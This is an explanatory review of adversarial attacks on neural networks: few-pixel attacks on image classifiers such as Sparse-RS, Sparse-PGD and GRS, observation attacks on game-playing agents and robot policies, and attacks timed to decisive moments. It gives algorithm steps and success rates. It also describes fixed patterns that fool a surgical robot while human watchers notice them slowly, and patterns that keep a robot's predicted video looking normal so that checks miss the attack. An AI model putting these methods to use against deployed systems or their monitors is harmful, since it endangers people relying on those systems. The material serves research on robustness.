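The first well-known few-pixel attack relied entirely on gradients. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) computed how each input value affects the probability of every class. Their saliency map gives an input value a high score if changing it would raise the probability of the attacker's chosen class and lower the probabilities of the others. The attack changes the highest-scoring values, recomputes the map, and repeats.

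Few pixels could raise the target class and lower the other classes on their own, so the attack searched for pairs. Suppose raising one pixel increases the target class at a rate of 5 but also increases the others at 0.1, while raising another pixel lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. On MNIST, this method produced the chosen wrong digit 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input size, from about 307,000 on MNIST to more than 11 billion for the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image.

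*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) avoids the search over pairs. It finds a nearby point on the boundary between two classes, treats the boundary there as flat, and changes the input value with the most influence on crossing it. If that value reaches its limit before the image crosses the flat boundary, the attack moves to the next most influential one. Real boundaries curve, so the attack repeats the procedure from the new image until the label changes.

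The limits on pixel values matter much more in few-pixel attacks than in dense ones. When Modas and colleagues ignored these limits, an earlier method fooled a VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels. After they clipped the values to the valid range, it succeeded on only 13%. SparseFool respects the range throughout. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), it changes 0.21% of the pixels on average (about 105 pixels) and takes 7 seconds per image. It stops only when the label changes, so it does not suit a test that allows a fixed number of pixels.

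### Sparse-RS: random swaps and a check

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, did without gradients. Their random search needs only the network's scores, and works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. Compute the margin.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and choose the same number of new pixels at random.
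3. Give the new pixels random extreme colours. The pixels that stay in the set keep theirs.
4. Query the network. Keep the swap if the margin fell, and otherwise go back to the previous set.
5. Repeat from step 2, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

With a budget of 50 pixels and a starting fraction of 0.3, the first swaps replace 15 pixels at a time, and swaps late in the search replace one or two. The shrinking swaps serve the same purpose as the shrinking differences in the evolutionary one-pixel attack, but Sparse-RS improves a single candidate instead of a population of 400. Every swap produces another set of exactly $k$ pixels, so the search stays within the budget despite its awkward shape.

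Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two ordinary ImageNet networks with at most 10,000 queries per image. Changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on VGG-16 and 4.2% on ResNet-50. A white-box version of PGD that projects onto the pixel budget reduced it to only 13.0% and 18.8%, so Sparse-RS was much stronger despite having less information about the networks. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly. It took 171 queries on average, but the median was 25, so many images need very little search at that budget.

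A linear model helps explain why random swaps need so few queries. An attacker who wants the $k$ most harmful of $d$ input values has to measure all $d$ of them. But an attacker may be content with any $k$ of the $m$ most harmful. Croce and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with inputs of 0 or 1, random single swaps then need on average fewer than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

queries. With $d$ = 150,528 and $k$ = 50, finding 50 values among the best 10,050 takes fewer than about 4,450 queries, against 150,528 to measure every value. The saving disappears if only a few hundred values are good enough.

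### Sparse-PGD: a mask and a set of values

Zhong and Liu made gradients work better under a pixel budget with Sparse-PGD, which writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The array $p$ holds a possible colour change for every pixel. The mask $m$ (not the margin here) is 1 at the $k$ pixels the attack changes and 0 elsewhere.

The values in $p$ need only stay within the valid colour range, so the attack can update them with signed gradient steps, as in PGD. The mask is harder because it contains only zeros and ones. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score and puts the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the mask. Each iteration has four parts:

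1. Run the network on the image with the $k$ selected changes and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move the colour changes in $p$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Raise the score of each pixel whose stored colour change would raise the loss according to the gradient, and lower the score of the others.
4. Select the $k$ highest scores again to form the new mask.

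Selecting the highest scores is not a smooth operation and has no useful gradient. In step 3, the attack therefore ignores the selection and uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped function of the score as the gradient.

Suppose the budget is one pixel, and pixel A scores 0.40 and pixel B 0.30. An update raises B to 0.38, and the mask still selects A. The next raises B to 0.46, so the attack restores A and applies the full change to B. Many small updates can therefore do nothing before one has a large effect that the gradient predicted badly. Sparse-PGD keeps the new mask whether the loss went up or down. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row, the attack redraws all the scores at random.

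Step 2 has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the $k$ selected pixels, which matches what the network received. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so that a pixel already has a promising colour when it enters the mask. Neither is always better, and Zhong and Liu use both.

By changing 20 pixels, either version of Sparse-PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 93.9% to 0.0%. Sparse-RS did the same, while SparseFool reduced it to 17.5%. The gradient gave a clearer advantage on a network for German traffic signs, with images enlarged to 224 × 224. With 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image, Sparse-PGD reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 18.0%. Zhong and Liu also found Sparse-PGD much stronger than Sparse-RS when they allowed fewer than about 1,000 iterations.

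*Fast LapSum* (2026) describes a more recent attack of the same type. It also selects exactly $k$ pixels when it runs the network, but computes gradients with a smooth approximation of the selection, which becomes sharper as the attack proceeds. The attack counts as a success only if it still works after the colours are rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so it can't rely on changes that would disappear when the picture was saved.

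### Sparse-AutoAttack: three runs and the worst result

Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD fail on different images, so Zhong and Liu combined them into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once one attack fools the network on an image, that image counts as broken and the later attacks skip it. The network's robust accuracy against the ensemble is therefore never higher than against the strongest of the three attacks alone.

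Different members of the ensemble do best at different budgets. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, Sparse-RS was the strongest member at 20 pixels, reducing robust accuracy to 20.0%, compared with 23.9% for projected Sparse-PGD. At 100 pixels, projected Sparse-PGD reduced it further than Sparse-RS did, to 0.3% compared with 1.7%. Zhong and Liu suggest that small budgets suit a search without gradients because there are fewer combinations to try.

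### What the check is worth when the gradient is useless

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes all these attacks as local searches over a set of pixels and their colours. At each step, a proposal rule suggests a change, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search keeps it. Sparse-RS proposes changes without using the gradient and accepts only improvements, which is called greedy acceptance. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them.

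A simple model in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker, and the attack may change $k = 20$ pixels. Each helpful pixel in the chosen set lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once the set contains 10 of them. The gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

If the search accepts every step, each set it tries is no better than a random one. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains at least 10 is at most

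$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one success in 7 × 10⁷ steps. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to pick 10 of the 20 pixels, and the second factor bounds the chance that all 10 are helpful.

With greedy acceptance, the search can collect helpful pixels one at a time. Suppose its set of 20 pixels starts with no helpful ones, and each step swaps one pixel at random. At first, a swap helps if it adds one of the 50 helpful pixels among the 1,004 outside the set, which takes about 20 steps. Progress slows as the set improves. Once the set has nine helpful pixels, a swap has to remove one of the 11 unhelpful pixels and add one of the 41 helpful pixels still outside. The chance of this is (11/20) × (41/1,004), so it takes about 45 steps. Collecting ten helpful pixels takes about 300 steps in total.

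The contrast assumes that the effects of pixels add up. In the paper's experiments on real networks, the effect of a swap closely matched the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports the assumption for two changes at a time, but not necessarily for ten. The example also assumes that the gradient is completely uninformative, but on many networks Sparse-PGD does far better than a blind search that accepts everything.

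### GRS: gradients for the proposal, the true loss for the decision

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the paper's own attack, combines the two approaches. It swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to make good swaps more likely:

1. Start with $k$ random pixels and random colours. Compute the margin and the gradient.
2. For each pixel outside the set, use the gradient to predict how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its most favourable extreme colour. For each pixel in the set, predict how much it contributes now.
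3. Draw the pixels to add at random, with better chances for those with high predictions. Draw the pixels to remove in the same way, with better chances for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Set each channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the margin according to the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap only if the loss really improved, and compute the next predictions from the new gradient.
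6. If the swap failed, do not propose any of the same pixels again until another swap succeeds.

As in Sparse-RS, the number of pixels per swap shrinks over time. It starts at 80% of the budget.

The draws in step 3 give each pixel a weight of $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is its prediction in standard deviations above the average. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. GRS uses $T = 4$ for additions, so a pixel three standard deviations above the average is only about twice as likely to enter as an average one. For removals it uses $T = 1$, so the same difference in score changes the weight by a factor of about 20.

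Removals can follow the ranking more closely because their predictions are better. On the undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.43 for removals and −0.17 for additions. If the scores follow a bell curve and the gradient is useless, drawing at $T$ = 4 still finds improvements at least 97% as often as a blind draw, but at $T$ = 1 the lower bound is only 61%. Real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve, so a few pixels would be drawn repeatedly without step 6.

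### Results on undefended networks

The paper compared the attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 steps or queries each. The figures below are robust accuracies.

| Undefended network | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 5 of 1,024 | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
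| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 10 of 1,024 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 20 of 50,176 | 23.9% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 50 of 50,176 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 100 of 50,176 | 0.3% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to attacks that change a handful of pixels. The one-pixel attack fails on most CIFAR-10 images, but changing five pixels reduces accuracy to 6.0%, and changing ten reduces it to almost zero. On ImageNet, GRS reduces the network's accuracy to 17.2% by changing 20 pixels, which is 0.04% of the image.

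GRS is not clearly stronger than the ensemble on these networks. At 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, GRS succeeded on 14 images where the ensemble failed and failed on 20 where the ensemble succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. At 100 pixels on ImageNet, GRS failed on six images where the ensemble succeeded and had no successes that the ensemble lacked, which is a statistically significant difference. GRS was significantly stronger in eight of the paper's 18 main comparisons, all of them on models trained to resist attacks.

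The older methods do much worse at the same budgets. GreedyPixel, which sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image, left 61.1% robust accuracy when it changed five pixels per CIFAR-10 image. The version of PGD that projects onto the pixel budget left 23.5%. Both had full access to the network, so their results show that gradients help an attacker little without a good way to revise the choice of pixels.

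Changing one part of GRS at a time showed that rejecting some swaps matters more than using the gradient. When the search accepted every swap, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% with five pixels on CIFAR-10, and from 3.3% to 27.3% with 50 pixels on ImageNet. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing both pixels and colours without the gradient raised robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network only from 5.8% to 7.1%. Choosing just the colours at random raised it to 6.7%, so most of the increase came from the colours.

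Some attacks work well without greedy acceptance. Projected Sparse-PGD accepts every step, yet it cut accuracy on ImageNet to 3.7% with 50 pixels. It keeps a running score for each pixel, which accumulates information from many gradients. GRS computes its scores afresh from the current gradient, so it would lose progress if it accepted bad swaps.

### What each attack costs

The paper measures computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one image. It counts the backward pass that computes a gradient as two more forward passes.

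| Attack | Cost per step | Cost of 10,000 steps | Seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 1 | 10,000 | 292 |
| Sparse-PGD, one version | 3 | 30,000 | 117 |
| GRS | 3 | 30,000 | 138 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | | up to 70,000 | 527 |

The times are for the undefended ResNet-18 with a budget of five pixels, on one NVIDIA L40 graphics card. GRS was 3.8 times as fast as the ensemble, a larger difference than we would expect from the pass counts. This is largely because the published Sparse-RS program is slow for reasons unrelated to the network. The comparison also runs every member of the ensemble on every image. In normal use, the ensemble skips images it has already attacked successfully, which saves a lot of work on an undefended network.

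GRS may be able to compute fewer gradients, because it computes one for every proposed swap but uses only those for the swaps it accepts.

The paper states several limits to its results. Its error bound applies to a single step and assumes a smooth network, whereas common networks are smooth only in pieces, so the bound can explain the measurements but not predict them. Three of the settings came from comparing nine variants on two ImageNet models, though they gave similar gains on separate test images. The paper also does not explain why GRS matched Sparse-RS on one model trained against pixel attacks and beat it on another, even though the gradient ranked pixels in the wrong order on both.

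### Attackers who cannot compute gradients

GRS and Sparse-PGD need the network's weights. An attacker who sees only class scores can still use Sparse-RS, but one who sees only the predicted label needs another method.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts a few-pixel attack with an image that the network already misclassifies, then restores groups of values to the original as long as the label stays wrong. Large groups work at first, when many of the changes are unnecessary, and smaller ones work later. A small learned model chooses the group size and the order. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label on CIFAR-10 and could change at most 1% of the image's values, this attack succeeded on 61% of images, compared with 25% for an earlier evolutionary method.

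Another option is a transfer attack. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) tested this on ImageNet with changes to 10% of the pixels. Sparse-PGD fooled the ResNet-50 it had access to on almost every image. The same changes fooled five other convolutional networks on at most 20.3% of images on average, and five transformers on at most 6.9%. The paper's setup lists a limit of 10/255 on the size of a change, so changes that can set a pixel to any value might transfer better.

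Zhong and Liu report higher transfer rates on CIFAR-10, where 40.0% to 56.7% of attacks using 20 unrestricted pixels transferred between a VGG11 and a ResNet-18. Those networks are small and the images are simple, so the ImageNet result is probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve against an unknown system.

### Rows, patches and strokes

Scattered single pixels are hard to reproduce on a real object. A damaged row on a display or a sticker on a road sign changes adjacent pixels, and several attacks change only groups of this kind. Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD to score whole rows or patches instead of individual pixels. Changing a single row of 224 pixels reduced the accuracy of an undefended network for 100 ImageNet classes from 83.0% to 5.2%. An adapted Sparse-RS only reduced it to 54.8%, so random search lost much of its effectiveness under this constraint.

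Keeping the pixels together makes the attack harder. Croce and colleagues had Sparse-RS place one square of 20 × 20 pixels anywhere in an ImageNet image, with 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG-16 and 79.5% for ResNet-50. When it could scatter 50 pixels, an eighth as many, it succeeded on nearly all images for the same networks.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) used thin rotated rectangles, which look like scratches or pen marks. Its black-box attack tries 25 random strokes, keeps the one that most reduces the network's confidence in its original label, then adds another the same way. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack removes one at a time and looks for a better replacement. At a nominal coverage of 1%, with strokes 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 92.8% of images, a ViT-B/16 transformer on 95.8% and a VGG-16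 on all of them.

The 1% limit applies to the average over a batch, so the strokes on a single image may cover more. The attack takes 0.22 seconds per image for ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, compared with 0.77 seconds for the square patches of Sparse-RS. Gupta and colleagues drew the strokes on digital images and do not assume that anyone could reproduce them on a real object.

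## Perturbing every observation of a reinforcement learning agent

An observation attack on a game-playing agent works much like an attack on an image classifier, repeated at every step. FGSM needs one adjustment because it raises the loss on the correct label, which a video game frame doesn't have.

### The agent's own choice as the label

Huang and colleagues used the policy's preferred action as the label. They assumed that a trained policy plays well, so pushing it off its first choice usually makes it play worse. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $p_a$ and prefers action $a^*$, the loss is $-\log p_{a^*}$, which FGSM increases as usual. The assumption can fail on a particular frame, because an agent that was about to make a mistake may play better under attack.

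A deep Q-network (DQN) needs one more step because it has no action probabilities. It estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the frame almost never alters which one is highest, so a loss based on the choice alone is flat and its gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

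$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_b p_b\,(\nabla_x Q_b - \nabla_x Q_{a^*}).$$

The gradient on the right follows from the softmax and the loss, and points toward inputs that raise the other actions' values relative to the preferred action's. It gives the most weight to the actions whose values are closest to the preferred action's. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

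### One frame of Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Its input is the last four images, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 values from 0 to 1. Suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the Q-values are 0.9 for up, 0.6 for staying put and 0.5 for down. The softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.41. After the attacker computes the gradient and adds the perturbation, the Q-values become 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, so the agent moves down.

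The agent repeats that action for four frames, or a fifteenth of a second at 60 frames per second. If the ball is still far away, the paddle has time to come back, although the attacker will alter the next input too. If the ball is close, it passes the paddle and the agent loses the point.

Huang and colleagues show two cases in which an attack made a DQN agent miss the ball when it would otherwise have made a good move. In one, FGSM changed the whole image so slightly that the difference vanished when they converted it to an 8-bit picture. In the other, they used an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. To first order, the best attack under such a budget pushes the most influential pixel values to their limits until the budget is used up. In this case, it created a false ball lower on the screen than the real one.

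### Four games and three training methods

In the full experiment, Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN and two methods that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy good enough to include. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

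Every combination of game and training method was vulnerable. In many cases, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Because each combination had so few policies, the ranking of the training methods is less certain than the finding that all of them were vulnerable.

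A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who can only edit the stored picture could not make it. The attacker needs access to the numbers between the image processing and the network. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest how someone might get that access, for example with malicious software in the program that processes the camera images. An attacker might also tamper with images that a robot sends to a computer over a wireless link.

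For the same $\varepsilon$, the ℓ1 attack lowered returns the most. Huang and colleagues allowed it the same total change as the dense attack, which is $\varepsilon$ times the number of values. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the total is 28.2, enough to flip 28 values from black to white across the four images. The resulting sparse perturbation is about 32 times as long as the dense one in Euclidean terms, so its advantage depends partly on how one measures size. It is also visible, since a person could see a second ball.

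### Policies the attacker cannot inspect

Huang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computed perturbations on their own agent, trained on the same game. In the easier version, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training method but not its random starting weights. In the harder version, the attacker trained their agent with a different method from the victim's.

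The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations from a differently trained agent significantly lowered the return, especially at larger $\varepsilon$. Under the ℓ1 budget, perturbations from an agent trained with a different method were almost as effective in most combinations. A false ball probably misleads any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas a faint pattern over the whole image depends more on one network's weights.

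An attacker who can query the victim could also estimate its gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input value. This takes two queries per value, or 56,448 for one Pong input. Xiao and colleagues classify the method as too slow to use while an agent is acting.

### Why small errors can ruin an episode

An attack that fools an image classifier on 5% of images leaves it right on the other 95%. But if an agent must make 100 correct choices in a row to finish an episode, and the attack causes an error at each step with a probability of 5%, the agent finishes only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its episodes. Most tasks allow some errors. In Pong, for example, an agent that misses the ball loses one point, and then a new rally begins.

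Errors also change what the agent sees next. A robot that reaches slightly too far left receives its next image from a slightly wrong position. A few such errors can take it into situations that its training hardly covered, where it can make further mistakes that the attacker did not directly cause.

Recent experiments on simulated robots fit this account. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added random noise of at most 4/255 to the camera images of a robot policy called FastWAM. Its success rate fell from 99% to 95% on tasks that test the handling of different objects, but from 94% to 52% on longer tasks. Two related policies showed the same contrast. Since the noise was not designed to mislead the policy, the damage on the long tasks probably came from small errors building up.

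### One pattern for every frame

An attacker also has to compute each perturbation before the next frame arrives, which at 60 frames per second is every 17 milliseconds. FGSM is fast enough, but the agent decides from four images, and FGSM computes a perturbation for all four together. By the time the last one arrives, the agent has already stored the first three, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) argue in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that anyone able to do that could replace the memory and would not need adversarial examples.

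Xiao and colleagues had already proposed a way around this. Their attack averages the gradients over the first frames of an episode, computes one perturbation from the average, and adds it to every later frame. They classify it as a real-time attack, but when Tekgul and Marchal timed it on Pong, the computation took five to seven seconds, enough time for the agent to make about 100 decisions without interference.

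Tekgul and Marchal moved all of this work to before the game. Their attacker has read access to the victim's network and proceeds as follows:

1. Record one episode and copy the network's weights.
2. Keep the inputs where the choice of action matters most, judged by how widely the softmax probabilities vary between actions.
3. Start with a perturbation of zero and go through these inputs. Wherever the perturbation does not yet change the agent's action, find the smallest addition that does, add it, and clip the result to the budget.
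4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the inputs, or until a set number of passes is over.

During the game, the attacker only adds the finished pattern, which takes 0.027 milliseconds. One version, UAP-S, has a separate pattern for each of the four images in the input, while the other, UAP-O, uses the same pattern for all four. The table gives results for a DQN agent playing Pong with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The return is the agent's score minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

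| Attack | Computation before the game | Computation during the game | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.0 |
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms per input | −21.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' attack | none | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 |

The agent went from winning every point to losing nearly every one, and a fixed pattern did almost as much damage as a new one computed for each input. Tekgul and Marchal found similar results with three training methods on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of method and game once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.004, while random noise of the same size made no significant difference. Fixed patterns work well on Atari games because the background stays the same and episodes look much alike.

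The attacks were less efficient against two simulated walking robots, where they needed an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. These robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so there is no list of Q-values to attack. Tekgul and Marchal instead lowered the network's estimate of how good the situation was, but a lower estimate does not necessarily lead to a worse movement.

### Current robot policies

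Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The following experiments apply the same kind of attack to policies that learned mainly by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly add a stage of reinforcement learning afterwards, but *RobustVLA* (2025) points out that such fine-tuning normally maximizes reward in undisturbed conditions and does not explicitly limit a model's sensitivity to noise. This gives little reason to expect that the added stage alone would protect a robot.

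The closest modern counterpart to Huang and colleagues' experiment is *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which ran PGD on every frame that the model OpenVLA received. The attack needs no labels. It perturbs each frame to make the image encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the clean frame. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not those of the language model that chooses the movement.

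| Largest change to any value | PGD steps | Tasks failed under attack | Tasks failed under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2% | 24.3% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7% | 25.2% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% | 23.9% |

Each figure averages four sets of 500 simulated episodes. Without any attack, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time, so random noise had almost no effect. With six steps instead of four, the attack also reached 100% failure at 4/255, which suggests that more than two steps could do more damage at 2/255. Even so, OpenVLA looks harder to disrupt than the Atari agents, since 2/255 is nearly eight times the change that often halved their returns. The tasks and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison.

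Zhang and colleagues also tried changing only the tenth of the image that the encoder attended to most, often the area around the robot's arm. At 4/255 with four steps, this caused 91.4% of tasks to fail, about the same as changing the whole image.

Each PGD step took 0.06 seconds on a high-end graphics card, so four to six steps take about a quarter to a third of a second per frame. The delay can be far longer on other models. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a physical surgical robot as it removed pieces of foam from a model wound and pushed a needle through artificial tissue. They tested three policies, including the vision-language-action model π0, and compared PGD on every frame with a fixed pattern computed beforehand. The table shows successes out of ten trials.

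| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed pattern | PGD on every frame | PGD time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam removal, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.08 s |
| Foam removal, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4.6 s |
| Foam removal, π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 s |
| Needle insertion, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 s |
| Needle insertion, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.8 s |
| Needle insertion, π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 s |

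PGD stopped every trial, but it also visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average to notice PGD and 6.3 seconds to notice the fixed pattern. The fixed pattern, though weaker, may therefore be better for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

A fixed pattern can also be much more effective than it was on the surgical robot. Dai and colleagues attacked eight world action models, which predict a short video of what will happen next along with the robot's movements. For each model and benchmark, they computed one pattern of at most 4/255 and added it to every frame from every camera in every task. On one simulated benchmark, three models fell from success rates of 94–100% to zero, and a fourth kept only 2–11%. On a second benchmark, no model stayed above 2%. The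 attacker needed full access to each model and frames from its training data.

A person or a program could check the predicted video before the robot moves, so Dai and colleagues computed a second pattern that also keeps the prediction close to normal. They tested it on one model from 200 starting positions. In 93% of cases the predicted video looked more like the robot's normal behaviour than like what the robot then did, and the robot's gripper ended up an average of 13 cm from its normal position.

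### Transfer between robot policies

Transfer is less consistent on robots than it was on Atari. Jin and colleagues found that a fixed pattern computed for ACT worked poorly on π0. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), Kalra, Patil and colleagues tested fixed patterns of up to 16/256 on five kinds of imitation-trained policy and found that the result depends heavily on the task. They applied a pattern computed for Diffusion Policy to a plain imitation policy. The plain policy still succeeded 93% of the time at the easy task of lifting a cube, but only 1% of the time at moving a can between bins, compared with 72% under random noise.

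How well a pattern transfers between two policies also depends on the direction. On the hardest task, fitting a square nut over a rod, the pattern made for Diffusion Policy cut the plain policy's success rate to 4%, but the pattern made for the plain policy left Diffusion Policy's at 93%. All five kinds of policy use the same type of image encoder, which may make transfer easier than it would be between unrelated robots.

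### Objects in view, and whether the robot recovers

An attacker who puts a patch or an object in front of the camera doesn't need to break into the video feed. Like the few-pixel attacks, this makes a large change to a small part of the image. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that in tests on a real robot, a patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a textured ball 3 cm across, which lowered the average success rates of π0 and another model by 31% to 40% over 13 tasks.

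Some robots recover as soon as the attack stops. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch made a robot arm stop while placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the experimenters removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. The policy was undamaged, and the bread was still within reach. On the surgical robot, small errors in direction sometimes snapped the needle, which later clean images could not undo. An attacker who needs only one irreversible mistake may not have to alter every frame.

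## Striking at chosen moments and steering the agent

Most of an agent's choices barely affect its score. In Pong, a wrong move usually loses a point only if the ball is close. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) perturbed the image at step 25, when the ball was far away, and the score did not change. Perturbing it at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

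Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, found the same pattern in language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. They stopped the agents at 294 points in 70 tasks and had them choose their next action again several times. The new choices made almost no difference to the final reward at more than half of these points, but the reward varied widely at around 10% of them.

An attacker who can find the decisive steps needs fewer perturbations, which makes the attack harder to notice. In Lin and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta_t$ and a switch $b_t$ for each of the $L$ steps in an episode. The switch is 1 if the attacker applies the perturbation and 0 if not, so the agent sees $s_t + b_t\delta_t$. The attacker tries to minimize the agent's return while perturbing at most $\Gamma$ steps. An exact solution is infeasible because there are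 $2^L$ ways to set the switches and each perturbation can change everything that follows, so attackers use heuristics.

### Three rules for choosing frames

Lin and colleagues measure how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite. If $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$, the attacker strikes when

$$\max_a p_a - \min_a p_a \ge \beta .$$

An agent with no preference among actions expects them all to work equally well, while a strong preference suggests that a wrong action would greatly reduce its reward. For a DQN agent, the attack first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax.

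Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, use the value function $V(s)$, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, to decide when to attack. The attacker attacks when $V(s)$ exceeds a threshold, to disrupt the agent when it is close to scoring.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, use the entropy of the action probabilities. With $m$ actions, they compute

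$$\zeta = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_a p_a \log p_a ,$$

which is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The attacker strikes when $\zeta$ is below a threshold.

The gap and the entropy often select the same moments to attack, but not always. Suppose a car can safely go left or straight on but would hit a wall if it turned right, and its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The gap is 0.44, which would exceed a moderate threshold. The entropy is 0.76, so an attacker looking for a confident agent would pass over this moment, even though turning right would cause a crash.

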